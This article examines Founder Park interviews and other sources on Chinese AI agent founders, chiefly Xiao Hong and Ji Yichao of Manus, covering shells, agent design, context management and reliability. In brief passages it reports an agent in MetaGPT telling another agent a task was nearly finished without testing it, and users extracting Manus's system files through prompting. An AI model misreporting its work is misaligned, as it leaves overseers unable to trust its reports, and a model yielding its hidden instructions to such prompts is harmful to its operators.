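# Founder Park's interviews with Chinese AI agent founders, including Xiao Hong of Manus

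## What is Founder Park, and who is Xiao Hong?

Founder Park is a Chinese media channel and community for AI startup founders, created by the Beijing technology publisher GeekPark (极客公园). GeekPark's founder, Zhang Peng, conducts many of its interviews. Since 2025, many of the interviews have been about AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to plan and carry out tasks in several steps, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Xiao Hong is the best-known Chinese founder of an AI agent company. His company released an agent called Manus in March 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying the company, and in August 2026 the company told its users that it would soon be independent again, as ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reported in *林俊旸和Manus，双双回到原点* (2026).

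Zhang Peng came to start-ups through journalism. According to *Peng Zhang*, his 2016 speaker biography for the Berlin conference re:publica, he started a magazine called Business Value in 2009 and GeekPark in 2010. GeekPark held an innovation festival every January and gave annual awards to new technical products, and Elon Musk, Eric Schmidt and Steve Wozniak had taken part in its conferences. Zhang had also studied how Microsoft, Apple, Baidu and Sina developed, and he advised and lectured to other companies, according to the World Economic Forum. He is not the Zhang Peng who heads Zhipu, a Chinese company that trains large language models.

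Publishing has always been only part of GeekPark's business. The 2016 biography also lists consulting for start-ups, and SXSW's *Peng Zhang*, written a year later for the Texas festival, adds investment. Participants supply these descriptions to SXSW, so this is GeekPark's own account of its work. Neither biography names the companies GeekPark invested in, so readers cannot tell from them whether it owns a share of a company whose founder Zhang interviews.

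Founder Park has the same mixture. Its page for a gathering around Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose lists its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, along with closed-door workshops, discussion groups for founders, a marketplace where early products can find their first users, and programmes that help companies sell abroad. Global Ready Community's *After-CES Night with GeekPark (极客公园)!* advertises the foreign side of this work, including field studies and meetups in cities such as San Francisco, Tokyo and London. Founder Park shares the hosting of its events with firms that want founders as customers or investments. For its *Founders & Builders Meetup*, timed to Google's I/O conference in 2026, the partners included Google Cloud with its reseller WebEye, and a law firm for start-ups. At the San Jose gathering, they included Llama Ventures, which invests in young AI companies, and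 EverMind, which sells memory software to agent developers.

It also runs an annual conference, AGI (artificial general intelligence) Playground. According to Visit Singapore's *AGI Playground 2026 @Singapore*, the organisers say more than 1,500 people attended in Beijing in each of three years, starting in 2023, and they scheduled the first edition abroad for 3 and 4 August 2026. They advertised the Singapore event as having "no pay-to-play stages", meaning that speakers do not buy their slots.

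### How an interview reaches its readers

Founder Park usually publishes first on its WeChat official account, which works like a newsletter inside the app. Its editors write up some pieces from livestreams and others from conversations on the AGI Playground stage. Copies then appear on the portals Sina and NetEase and on the start-up news site 36Kr, where people who do not use WeChat normally read them. The copies vary in quality. For example, Sina's copy of GeekPark's (极客公园) *从认识彼此，到一起做有价值的事* (2026) links to the WeChat original, but its whole body is a single image, so readers cannot search or copy the text.

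NetEase's (网易) *下一站AI创业主线* (2026) is a much better preserved copy of a stage conversation, reposted by GeekPark. At AGI Playground 2025, Zhang questioned three investors: Zheng Jingwei of Jingya Capital, Santi Subotovsky of the Silicon Valley firm Emergence Capital, and Jiang Shanshan of Alibaba's strategic investment arm. Founder Park edited the talk and posted it on WeChat on 27 June 2025. The NetEase copy is dated 28 September 2026, fifteen months later. It shows this date at the top and the original date in a single line beneath the summary, so a hurried reader could easily mistake opinions from mid-2025 for current ones.

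Before Zhang begins, the editors write an introduction contrasting general agents, meant for any task a user brings, with vertical agents, built for one trade or one kind of task. This contrast recurs in many founder interviews. The editors write that large companies are building general agents and that the real opening for founders is in vertical ones. They then list takeaways and invite readers to join a group of more than 8,000 people interested in AI products, promising exposure for members' own products.

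The editing can also make a statement sound more certain. The first part of the talk is about multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. In the transcript, Subotovsky says he feels "we may have" overestimated their short-term effect and underestimated their long-term potential. In the section heading, this becomes a flat statement about what everyone has got wrong. Small changes like this are common in journalism, but a reader who quoted only the headings or the takeaways would credit the speakers with more certainty than they expressed.

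Such interviews are good evidence of what a founder wanted the public to hear at a given date, and fairly good evidence of design decisions, because the founder was there when the team made them. They are much weaker evidence of revenue, reliability or a lead over competitors. An interviewer on a stage has little means of checking such claims, and a publisher that depends on founders for its events, its community and possibly its investments has some reason not to press them. This does not show that Founder Park softened any particular interview, but a founder's account of how well a product works needs support from someone outside the company.

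When Manus launched, for example, users learned something from the product that the company's publicity had left out. In the first days, the company said only that it used several models for different tasks. Users then prompted Manus to disclose its own system files, which pointed to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, an article the China-focused newsletter published shortly after the launch, reported that Manus might use Claude and later added that a co-founder had confirmed it.

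Xiao gave many interviews, not all of them to Founder Park. Zhang Xiaojun, a journalist with no part in Founder Park, conducted the three-hour podcast interview that circulated widely in March 2025. It is easy to attribute her interview to Zhang Peng by mistake because they share a surname and covered the same subject.

### Agent, base model and shell

ChinaTalk reported that early users had Manus rebook airline flights. That task is enough to explain the main terms. Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's morning flight.

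The traveller could describe the problem to a base model, the large language model that AI products run on. On its own, a base model takes in text and returns text. It can explain what airlines usually owe passengers or draft a complaint, but the traveller still has to find and book the new flight.

An agent can do the booking. The software around the model sends it the goal, such as reaching Shanghai before the evening, and a list of tools it may use, such as a browser. The model chooses an action, perhaps opening the airline's website. The software carries out the action and sends back what is now on the screen, and the model chooses again. This continues until the traveller has a new ticket or the agent gets stuck. Developers call this software the harness. It supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and it sets limits, such as requiring the traveller's consent before any payment.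 Mistakes are also more serious than in a chat, because an agent that misreads a date may buy a ticket for the wrong day.

The company selling this service can rent a model from another company instead of training one, and pay by the token, a small unit of text. A product built on someone else's base model is called a shell, or wrapper. People mostly use the Chinese term, 套壳, as an insult. Manus is a shell by this definition. Its makers train no base model and use outside ones, including Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Manus的生存悖论* (2026), an essay that the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished from a WeChat account. The definition doesn't specify how much work goes into the shell. In the flight example, the shell includes the browser control, the login handling and the pause before payment, and a traveller would quickly notice if any of them worked badly. Xiao has used the word about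 other people's products without contempt.

### Xiao Hong's career up to the launch

Xiao studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where by his own account he had poor grades and built WeChat tools with classmates who were better engineers. In 2015 he founded Nightingale Technology. ChinaTalk dates the company's main product, Yiban, to this period. Yiban was an assistant for people who publish through WeChat accounts, as Founder Park does, and it won early funding from the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund.

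Xiao built his second product, Weiban, on the official interfaces of WeCom, Tencent's workplace app. In December 2019 Tencent, which also owns WeChat, had released a version of WeCom that connected to ordinary WeChat contacts and group chats. Many businesses were then managing their customers with unofficial add-ons to personal WeChat accounts, and Xiao expected a crackdown on these add-ons. About half a year after he built Weiban, at the end of May 2020, Tencent blocked WeTool, the largest of them. According to Huxiu, Xiao wrote a guide for stranded WeTool customers and posted it at two in the morning. By six it had more than 100,000 views, and for some time afterwards several hundred companies a day signed up for Weiban without any marketing. The data company Minglue later bought Weiban, which ChinaTalk calls Xiao's first major financial success.

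Xiao left Minglue in 2022 to build Monica, an assistant that ran as a browser extension. Its early pitch was ChatGPT for Google, meaning a language model's answers alongside ordinary search. A retrospective cited by Huxiu dates the start of the project to 20 November 2022, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But in a January 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in part, Xiao admitted that he did not believe in AI's potential at first and stayed cautious through the excitement of late 2022.

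Xiao decided early to build Monica for ordinary users, partly because Jasper, an American company that sold AI writing software, had talked of bringing AI to every text box on the internet but gave priority to business customers. He also decided to sell it abroad, where he saw a larger and more commercially viable consumer market, although none of the founders had lived outside China for long. In the first half of 2023, Monica added all the major models because users asked for them. The extension requested wide access to what people did in their browsers, including permission to log keystrokes, and Xiao described the data it gathered as one of the company's key assets. Tencent and Sequoia Capital China led a funding round in 2023.

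ChinaTalk reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered $30 million for the company in early 2024. ByteDance wanted to fold the team and its technology into its assistant, Doubao, but Xiao turned the offer down. At the end of the year he closed a funding round at a valuation of nearly $100 million, about three times the offer. ChinaTalk gives no source for the $30 million figure, so it is uncertain.

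By then Xiao had two co-founders who would be important to the next product. Zhang Tao took charge of product. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had been selling software since he was at school. In the summer of 2009, after his second year of senior high school, he began writing an alternative iPhone browser called Mammoth, which he designed, programmed, tested and ran alone. It went on sale in Apple's App Store in December 2010. Huxiu reports that Ji told Zhang Xiaojun's podcast it brought in more than $300,000 over its life. Many Chinese users couldn't pay because they had no international credit card, so he cracked his own program and put a free copy on Chinese forums. He left school at 17 to work on the browser, and Xu Xiaoping, an investor, gave him 1.5 million yuan and let him work as he chose. According to ChinaTalk, Ji joined Xiao in late 2022, at the start of Monica.

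Butterfly Effect, the company behind Monica, launched Manus on 6 March 2025. According to ifeng Tech, Manus opened a virtual computer in the cloud, where it could look things up, write code and make slides. The company publicized the launch carefully, with a polished video in English and early access for chosen YouTubers and Twitter users. It presented Manus as the first general agent and said it beat OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool for long research reports, on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. Only people with an invitation code could try Manus. Sellers reportedly asked 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for a code, though ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid so much. The product was already slowing down under the demand.

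## What did Xiao Hong say about agents, products and models?

No text of a 2025 conversation between Zhang Peng and Xiao seems to be publicly available, so the sources for Xiao's views from that period are his interviews with other people. The fullest is the March 2025 podcast with Zhang Xiaojun, who reports on Chinese technology companies and their investors. Her episodes run from two to seven hours, according to Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. A listener, Li Wei (立委), summarised the conversation in English in *Xiao Hong (Red)* (2025), a week after Manus launched. Li Wei admired Xiao and wrote of backing him "without hesitation" as an investor. The summary is a good guide to the outline of Xiao's arguments but not to his exact words.

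ChinaTalk translated passages from several other interviews. One dates from January 2024, when Monica was still the company's main product, but ChinaTalk does not name the interviewer. It gives neither a date nor an interviewer for Xiao's remarks on user data and office work. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, Bloomberg, 2025) mentions a February 2025 interview with Tencent News in which Xiao said he wanted to compete globally. It does not name the interviewer either, so this may or may not be the conversation that Zhang Xiaojun published in March.

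### Why he would not train a base model

In the January 2024 interview, Xiao said he would not consider working on large models unless his business was large enough. A company has to pay for training before it earns anything from the model, and Monica had too few customers to spread that cost over. Figures reported a year later support him. Rai and colleagues wrote that building a cutting-edge system from scratch can cost tens of millions of dollars, while Chinese media reported that Butterfly Effect had raised more than $10 million. A single attempt could therefore have used up all the money the company had raised.

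Xiao also expected model services in China to become part of cloud computing, with the cloud companies adapting models for each customer. A start-up that sold access to its own model would have to compete with the owners of the data centres. He said he had discussed this with his chief technology officer and concluded that they could leave the work to others.

Investors were slower to reach this view. Xiao recalled speaking in February 2023 to an investor who was interested only in large models and would not discuss products, no matter how Xiao asked. Valuations fell the next month. Xiao said people then began to agree that a company should either aim for a technical breakthrough or build an application for a fairly self-contained job, and he chose the latter.

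Xiao's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, made the case more bluntly in a December 2025 interview with Zhang Xiaojun. AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands* recounts the interview. Ji called starting with model training a "model lottery" because a company cannot know whether its model will win, and even a winning model may leave it without a product that anyone pays for.

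The company still did some training. Ji said in March 2025 that the Qwen models in Manus were fine-tuned, which means they were trained further on examples of the work they would have to do. Fine-tuning costs far less than making a base model.

### Why he thought a shell could be a real business

Xiao gave the example of Poe, an app that lets people use models from several companies in one place. In March and April 2023, he said, it was the fastest-growing AI product in the world apart from ChatGPT, and it was essentially a shell around a large model. He told investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal", and Monica took the same approach.

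Poe's growth is good evidence that people wanted a convenient shell in the spring of 2023, but weaker evidence of a lasting business, since we can't tell from fast growth how many users stayed or how much money Poe had left after paying for the models. Monica supports Xiao's argument better. Ji said it earned enough for the team to take its time over Manus and turn down ideas they did not believe in, but he was speaking as a co-founder, and AI Proem's retelling has no figures for Monica's profit.

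Ji also explained why one shell may be worth more than another. He compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish, because Monica was only as good as its model. Manus was more like a cooked seafood dish. It still needed a good model, but much of its quality came from the team's work, such as keeping a long task running and handling failed steps. So the usual complaint about shells, that anyone with the same model could make the same thing, fits Monica better than Manus.

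### Five stages of AI products

In the podcast with Zhang Xiaojun, Xiao divided the history of AI applications into five stages: Jasper, ChatGPT, Monica, Cursor and agents.

With Jasper, she fills in boxes for the audience and the theme, and gets marketing text. With ChatGPT, she can ask in her own words, but she has to paste in the rivals' prices herself. Monica runs in her browser, so it can read the rival's page she has open and offer to summarise it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, is a vertical agent for programming. It can write the comparison page for her if she is willing to use a programmer's tool. At the fifth stage, she describes what she wants and goes back to serving customers. The agent divides the job into steps, visits the three sites, builds the page and reports its results as they come.

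Li Wei describes this last way of working as asynchronous, meaning the user does not have to wait for each reply. At least one outside user found that Manus worked this way. Yong Qian, founder of the company OmniEdge, told Bloomberg that it listed tasks, worked through them one at a time, fixed problems along the way and asked questions when it needed new instructions.

Xiao saw products fitting ordinary people's habits more closely across all five stages, while also doing more. This also explains why he wanted a second product when Monica was already making money. An extension like Monica can understand the page on the screen, but it still leaves most of the work to the user.

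Xiao is a founder, and his history puts his own products at the third and fifth stages. The earlier kinds of product remained in use after the later ones appeared, and most people who use ChatGPT still type questions into it. Other companies also helped open the fifth stage. Rai and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released agents before Manus that could operate a computer and carry out tasks in several steps.

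### The "new Andy-Bill law"

The later stages needed better models than the earlier ones, and other companies were making those models. Xiao turned this into a rule that he called the new Andy-Bill law. The old law was a computer industry joke that Bill Gates's software at Microsoft used up whatever speed Andy Grove's chips at Intel added. In Xiao's version, the model companies take Intel's place. They release a model that reasons better, and application companies use up the improvement in products that can plan, write code and operate other software.

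The joke was a complaint that faster computers felt no faster to the people who bought them. Xiao meant his law as encouragement, because he thought applications could turn gains in model ability into something users would notice.

Suppose a new model makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, where the old one made a mistake in one out of twenty. Somebody chatting with it might hardly notice, but an agent that needs twenty correct steps in a row would finish about 82% of its tasks instead of 36%, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one. The developer would get this improvement just by changing the model. It follows that developers should avoid building in rules that a better model would not need, a principle the Manus team put as "less structure, more intelligence".

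The comparison with Intel has a weakness, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell applications to the public as well as models to application companies. Intel did not sell an operating system, so Microsoft could use up the added power of each new chip without worrying that Intel would take its customers. Xiao urged people not to set model companies and application companies against each other, but whether they compete also depends on the model companies.

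### Building for an ability that does not exist yet

If applications gain whenever models improve, the company that is ready first should gain most. Xiao therefore advised founders to predict what models will be able to do next, build a product that needs that ability, and wait for a model that has it. Li Wei says Xiao was half joking.

Suppose a start-up in early 2024 follows the advice and tries to sell an agent that rebooks cancelled flights. Models can read an airline's website but tend to go wrong after ten or so clicks, and the founders expect that to change within six months. Meanwhile, they build the rest of the product: browser control, secure password storage, a pause before payment and a way to compensate travellers for wrong tickets. The agent fails constantly in tests. When a better model comes out, they switch to it and most bookings go through. If a rival starts work that day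 and needs four months to build the same things, the start-up has the market to itself for that time.

If the model comes a year late, a team that costs $100,000 a month will have spent another $1.2 million without extending its lead, because the rival still needs only four months to catch up. The founders could reduce the loss by selling a weaker version in the meantime, perhaps one where the traveller approves every click, or they could give up.

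Xiao's own team worked for about six months on one such product, a browser designed around AI, then dropped it. According to *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), notes on Ji's interview, part of the reason was that small models running on the user's device were still too weak. In AI Proem's account, the team also doubted that it could win much of the market from the big platforms, and it could not say what the browser would offer that Monica didn't.

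Even if the ability arrived on time, it might not help the start-up much. The company that trained the new model might add flight booking to its own subscription on the day of release. It would have known about the ability first, and it would not have to pay another company for it. The start-up would have to offer something the model company had not built, such as better compensation for mistakes or the freedom to switch to a rival's model.

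The Manus team soon faced competition from OpenAI. Data Phoenix's *Manus vs OpenAI* reports that co-founder Zhang Tao appeared on stage 24 hours after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, just after a head-to-head comparison. Huxiu's essay on the company argues that head starts like Manus's are getting shorter because ChatGPT, Perplexity and others add agent functions so quickly.

The same essay presents Xiao's career as a series of well-timed early moves, but its examples don't test his advice very well. Weiban depended on a forecast about Tencent's rules, not model abilities. Monica's reported ten-day head start on ChatGPT is too short to matter much. Manus may be a better example, since Xiao later pointed out that it appeared before Codex and Claude Cowork (华尔街见闻, *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现*).

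Accounts also differ on how much Xiao foresaw. The Chinese business outlet LatePost wrote in *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (2026) that he tried GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, before ChatGPT existed, saw what the technology made possible and brought in Ji and Zhang Tao. But in January 2024, Xiao had admitted to early doubts. He could have been interested in the technology and still doubted it, but the 2024 account is better evidence of what he thought at the time because it is closer to the events and less flattering to him.

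### The YouTube test

The best-known story from the podcast is about a test the team ran while developing Manus. They asked the agent how many animals appeared at a particular moment in a YouTube video. It opened the video and, without being told to, used a control to skip ahead. It found the right moment, examined the picture and gave an answer. In the summary, Li Wei calls the control both a fast-forward "button" and a "key", so it is unclear whether the agent used a keyboard shortcut. Xiao said the experience made you feel that you were "creating a life".

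If the story is accurate, the agent could choose a sensible action that its developers hadn't scripted. That was an advantage over older automation software, which would have needed an instruction for skipping ahead. The base model had very probably been trained on many explanations of YouTube's controls, which are all over the internet, so the agent didn't necessarily invent anything.

One success does not show how often the agent would succeed again. Xiao had an incentive to tell the best story from months of testing, and the summary does not mention how many attempts failed, or even whether the number of animals was correct. A proper test would give the agent a few hundred questions about different videos and measure how many it answered correctly and how long each answer took. Ashutosh Shrivastava, a software developer in Bangalore who built a website and a game with Manus, told Bloomberg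 he had seen nothing like it, while other early users complained of factual mistakes and crashes mid-task.

### Competing with larger companies

Xiao expected ByteDance and other large companies to catch up quickly in agents, but he still thought there would be room for people who cared about making applications. His reason was that founders should think in terms of game theory instead of logical reasoning.

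Xiao's example of logical reasoning was the argument that Baidu will make the best recommendation product because it has the best algorithm engineers and recommendation is an algorithm problem. But ByteDance, a newcomer, built its business on recommendations and became one of Baidu's strongest competitors. The argument failed because it considered only existing companies. A new company can change what the others have to do, and Xiao put DeepSeek, the Chinese model company, in this category. Li Wei reports that Xiao saw DeepSeek's rise as unexpectedly good for application companies.

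This is a loose use of the term "game theory", which normally means working out what each player will do given the choices of the others. Xiao's point was that people who base forecasts on today's strongest companies overlook those that do not exist yet. That is a sound reason not to assume that the giants will win everything, but it gives no particular reason to think that Manus would be the exception, since many other newcomers challenged Baidu and lost. Xiao's example is also not enough to support Li Wei's conclusion that model companies and applications will probably coexist for a long time.

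Xiao advised founders who were ahead to be "more aggressive, super aggressive". He wanted Chinese founders to be more aggressive abroad as well. In a passage that ChinaTalk translated, he argued that every country was turning inward but still hoped its own entrepreneurs would go out into the world. He admitted he was not the obvious person to do it, and joked that if another founder had lived in the United States, he would have chosen to work with that founder over himself. But he believed the global market was large enough to support him while he learned.

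Xiao said founders should take geopolitics into account but could not hope to control it. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, LatePost reported.

### User data and office work

If every company can use the same models, an application company needs some other advantage over its rivals. Xiao said that the private data Monica's browser extension gathered, along with information about what the user was doing at the time, would help set the company apart, though it might not guarantee success. For example, an assistant that has seen a user's last ten reports could write the eleventh in the same style, while a rival with the same model would have no earlier reports to work from.

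The data is an advantage only if Monica uses it, and ChinaTalk's translation has no example of Monica doing so. OpenAI and Google could also collect such data, and from many more people. Trust is a greater difficulty, because the keystrokes Monica could log may include passwords and private messages, and ChinaTalk thought the leak of Manus's system files hinted at wider security problems. Collecting more data also worsened Xiao's political problem, because foreign governments were already suspicious of Chinese-owned apps that gather information on their citizens.

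Xiao also said that white-collar life might be "a detour for mankind". He said that for most of history people combined physical work with cultural and spiritual life. In the past hundred years or so, large numbers of them began doing intense mental work at a desk for eight hours or more a day, and he connected this with the spread of diabetes and high blood pressure. He thought that if AI took over these tasks, people could work fewer hours, look after their health and give more time to culture.

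Ji described the purpose of Manus more modestly. He said the team had never designed it to replace people and thought of it as a tool that could relieve "a pair of hands", for example for someone who produces online media. For Xiao's hope to come true, office workers whose tasks disappear would need employers to pay them the same salary for shorter hours, or money from somewhere else, or they would simply lose their jobs. In the passage ChinaTalk translated, Xiao does not discuss where the income would come from.

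## How much do the founders leave to the model?

If applications gain whenever models improve, as Xiao argued, a developer has to decide how much of a task to plan in advance and how much to leave to the model. GeekPark discussed this question with Li Bojie in a two-hour livestream on 13 March 2025, a week after Manus launched. Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a voice-assistant start-up, and previously built networks for AI computing clusters at Huawei. The English transcript is GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025). Li had no part in building Manus and wasn't sure which model it ran on, so his account is more reliable on how Manus behaved than on how it worked internally.

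### One question, two kinds of agent

Li divided agents into compiled and interpreted ones, terms he had seen online. In programming, a compiler translates a whole program before it runs, while an interpreter works through it as it runs. The developer of a compiled agent fixes the workflow in advance, often by connecting boxes on a platform such as Dify or Coze. In an interpreted agent such as Manus, the model chooses each next step during the task.

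His example was a question about a company's internal documents. A compiled agent answers it in three steps: the model turns the question into keywords, the software searches the documents, and the model writes an answer from the results. An interpreted agent starts with only the question. It works out which company the user means, looks for its document collection, finds the search page and picks its own keywords. If the results look wrong, it can change the keywords and search again, or try Google.

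Suppose an employee asks whether she can claim for a taxi from the airport, and the rule is in a document that mentions only "ground transport". The compiled agent searches for "taxi" and "airport", finds an old travel newsletter and writes its answer from that. Its workflow has no step for searching again, even if the model could tell that the newsletter doesn't answer the question. The interpreted agent can try other words and has a good chance of finding the rule.

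If the company has no rule about taxis, though, the interpreted agent may do worse. The compiled agent finds nothing and can say so, but the interpreted agent might go on to search Google and present other companies' usual practice as the policy. The interpreted agent is also slower because it plans from scratch each time. Li said a small job could take it ten minutes. The host asked him to imagine paying $2 for each Manus task. At that price, 1,000 such questions a day would cost a company $2,000.

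Li therefore expected both kinds to last, much as people with computers still use calculators. He said that for a simple, fixed process, 99% stability is not as good as 100%. This slightly overstates the reliability of compiled agents, which come near 100% only on the cases their developers foresaw and usually still need a model to write the answer.

Li had seen the freedom of an interpreted agent prove useful in one of his tests, when Manus's virtual machine broke down halfway through a task. A fixed workflow would have reported an error and stopped, but Manus asked Li to open the web page himself and paste in its code so that it could finish. But the host said that when a colleague asked Manus how to make a horror film, it spent 25 minutes on a Bilibili video, read one web page, then went back to the same video. Li said it would be a disaster if his own product did that.

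### "Less structure, more intelligence"

In its slogan, the Manus team favours interpreted agents. Li and the host traced the idea to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who had just won the Turing Award. In Li's summary, researchers spent decades building their own knowledge into AI programs, and general methods that used more computing power and data kept overtaking those programs. "Structure" here means human experience built into the system.

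Li had watched this happen with Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot. The team added a skill every week, such as writing couplets, writing poems or solving riddles, and trained each one separately. Xiaoice seemed able to do everything until somebody typed a long question of a kind the team hadn't prepared for. A single large language model now handles all these tasks.

Li's more recent example was DeepSeek's R1. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, other labs tried to copy it by training a second model to grade every step of the reasoning. Li said none of them succeeded. DeepSeek rewarded its model only for a correct final result, and the model learned to reason without being shown how.

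Both examples concern training models, where computing power can replace human rules because the model learns. Manus doesn't train a base model, and deleting a rule from its harness doesn't teach the model anything. The principle applies to Manus only indirectly, because other companies train the models and the Manus team tries to avoid rules that would limit a better one. That is a sensible policy for a company that pays to use other companies' models, but DeepSeek's success with R1 is not much evidence for it.

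Li also pointed out that Manus had plenty of structure of its own, with separate agents for operating a computer, writing code and searching. He called this an engineering technique to make up for what a single agent couldn't yet do. He was sceptical of going further and copying human organisations. When he tried MetaGPT, a system in which agents play the members of a software team, the programmer agent told the product manager agent that a task was almost finished without having tested it. The front-end and back-end agents argued over which of them should change a format.

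### How Ji says Manus works

Later in 2025, Ji described the company's methods to other developers in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. His host, Lance Martin of the agent software company LangChain, cited Manus's own figure of around 50 tool calls for a typical task. Each call adds its result to the context, which is all the text the model has when it chooses the next step. Models tend to perform worse as the context grows.

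Manus gives the model a small, fixed set of basic tools for reading and writing files, running commands, searching and operating a browser. Ji said a long list of tools takes up context and makes the model more likely to call the wrong tool or one that doesn't exist. Manus therefore puts most other abilities inside the virtual machine it opens for each session. If a user uploads a recording, for example, the model can use a command to run a speech recognition program already installed there. The team can add more programs without changing the list of tools.

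The other half of the design is choosing what the model should still see late in a long task. Ji said that even if a model accepts a million tokens, quality usually starts to fall much earlier, often at around 200,000, when the model repeats itself and slows down. Manus starts cutting the context between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

Manus begins with what Ji calls compaction. When the agent saves a long report to a file, the record of that action contains the whole report. Manus can later delete the text from the record and keep only the file's location, because the model can open the file again if necessary. Ji considers it important that the text can be recovered, because nobody can predict which earlier result will matter ten steps later. Manus might shorten the oldest half of the tool calls and leave the newer ones complete. If it shortened them all, the model might imitate the shortened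 records and leave out necessary details in its next call.

When compaction no longer frees much space, Manus summarises the history. Summarising loses details permanently, so Manus may first save the full history in a log file that the model can search. It also keeps the last few tool calls word for word, so that the model continues from where it left off and in the same style.

These rules leave the model free to choose its next action, which is what "less structure" means in practice at Manus. The rules still involve a lot of human design, and they depend on where current models begin to fail. Ji told the audience he didn't know how long his methods would last.

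### Whether to train the model further

Ji advised start-ups to rely on general models for as long as possible, a view he had reached through his own mistakes. At an earlier company he trained language models from scratch, and each round of training and testing took one or two weeks. The product could not improve any faster, and the company did not yet know whether anyone wanted it.

He also warned against the cheaper course of taking a strong open model and training it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The developer usually has to define the set of possible actions before training. Ji said his team had tried this and found it "another trap". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services, then took Manus from a small set of actions to one that could grow without limit,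 so training on the old set would no longer have matched what the agent had to do.

Li, by contrast, thought that reinforcement learning could protect a start-up from competitors. A company could collect good examples from its own trade, train a model on them, and repeat the training whenever a better base model came out. In his hypothetical example, training raises a model's ability from 5 to 10. When a new base model arrives at 20, the company trains it too and reaches 25. He had some evidence that such training could be cheap, since a Berkeley doctoral student had spent only tens of dollars teaching a small model to solve an arithmetic game.

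The game has fixed rules and an answer that a computer can check, which are close to ideal conditions for this kind of training. A vertical agent that handles one type of insurance claim might have similar conditions. A general agent constantly gets new tools and unfamiliar requests, so Ji's warning seems right for Manus, and Li's plan seems better suited to a vertical agent. Li was also describing what he hoped start-ups would do, while Ji was reporting what had gone wrong for him.

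### Why this is a bet on better models

The arithmetic behind Xiao's law has a larger effect over 50 steps, about the length of task that Manus calls typical. Again assuming that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from them, an agent that succeeds at 98% of its steps would finish about 36% of such tasks (0.98⁵⁰), and one that succeeds at 99.8% would finish about 90%. These figures are illustrative and do not measure any product.

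The compiled agent in Li's example calls the model only twice, once for the keywords and once for the answer. At 98% reliability per call, both calls succeed about 96% of the time, and the better model raises this only to 99.6%. The choice of model therefore matters little to a developer who has fixed the workflow. The 50-step agent is a poor product now but may be a good one after the next model release, so Xiao's advice to build ahead of the models suits this design.

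Real agents sometimes notice their mistakes. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then retries the step once with the same chance of success.

| Success per step | 50 steps, no recovery | 50 steps, with the check and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 69% |
| 98% | 36% | 89% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 99% |

When the model gets 98% of steps right, adding the check helps almost as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. So a company that rents its model can still make its agent much more reliable. But the table assumes that the check never rejects a correct step and that the agent can undo a wrong one. Some steps, such as rewriting a file, can be undone, but sending an email can't. A second attempt also helps less when the model has misunderstood the request, because it will probably misunderstand it again.

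Programming is a good field for agents partly because a computer can do much of the checking. Li said coding agents often fix one part of a program and break another, which he blamed on projects having too few automatic tests to catch this. Even in programming, he gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, only about an 80% chance of completing a task from start to finish.

### Zhang Haoran's agent without a workflow

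Zhang Haoran, the founder of Agencize AI, was more hostile to fixed workflows than Li. He told Founder Park that every agent that makes users build a workflow in advance is wrong. Zhang had spent more than a decade building productivity tools, and his new product had not yet come out when Founder Park published the interview on 6 January 2026. NetEase (网易) has a copy, titled *两次拿到陆奇投资，张浩然这次想用 Agencize AI 干掉所有工作流 Agent* (2026).

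His reason was that most people can't describe their work as a series of steps. Older automation tools such as Zapier and n8n require users to specify what one application should do after something happens in another. Zhang Haoran said that anyone who can think this through will find it easy to build the automation, but people without technical training get stuck before they start building. He thought an agent was most useful while the user was still working out what they wanted.

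He described a psychologist who had joined the waiting list. Every day the psychologist went through his WhatsApp conversations with patients, wrote reports and added them to each patient's page in Notion, a note-taking app. He then scheduled the next appointments in Google Calendar, with a link to the right page. He had tried n8n and Zapier without success. With Agencize, he would describe the job in ordinary words. The AI would do it once with his tools and ask whether that was right. He would correct it, and after he approved a second attempt, the task would run at nine every morning.

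Zhang Haoran says this removes the workflow, but a task that runs every morning in an approved way is close to a compiled agent. The difference is that the AI works out the procedure and the user only has to judge whether it is correct. This seems a good compromise, because the slow, uncertain exploration happens mainly at the beginning, when the user is there to watch it.

However, the approval covers less than it may seem to. Zhang Haoran said his typical users follow fairly fixed steps, but the content of each step varies a lot. The psychologist would approve the procedure after seeing one day's conversations. If two patients with the same first name wrote to him a week later, the agent could put a report on the wrong page, and his earlier approval would not prevent it. He would need another check on mornings when something unusual happened.

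At that stage, according to 网易's copy, Zhang Haoran also said that accuracy was relative and that what mattered was whether the result met the user's expectations. Even when some details were wrong, he said, users were impressed, because they realised how capable the AI was and blamed their own unclear instructions. That may be true of somebody trying a new product for a few minutes, but meeting users' expectations would be a bad standard for medical notes.

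### Approval, errors and liability

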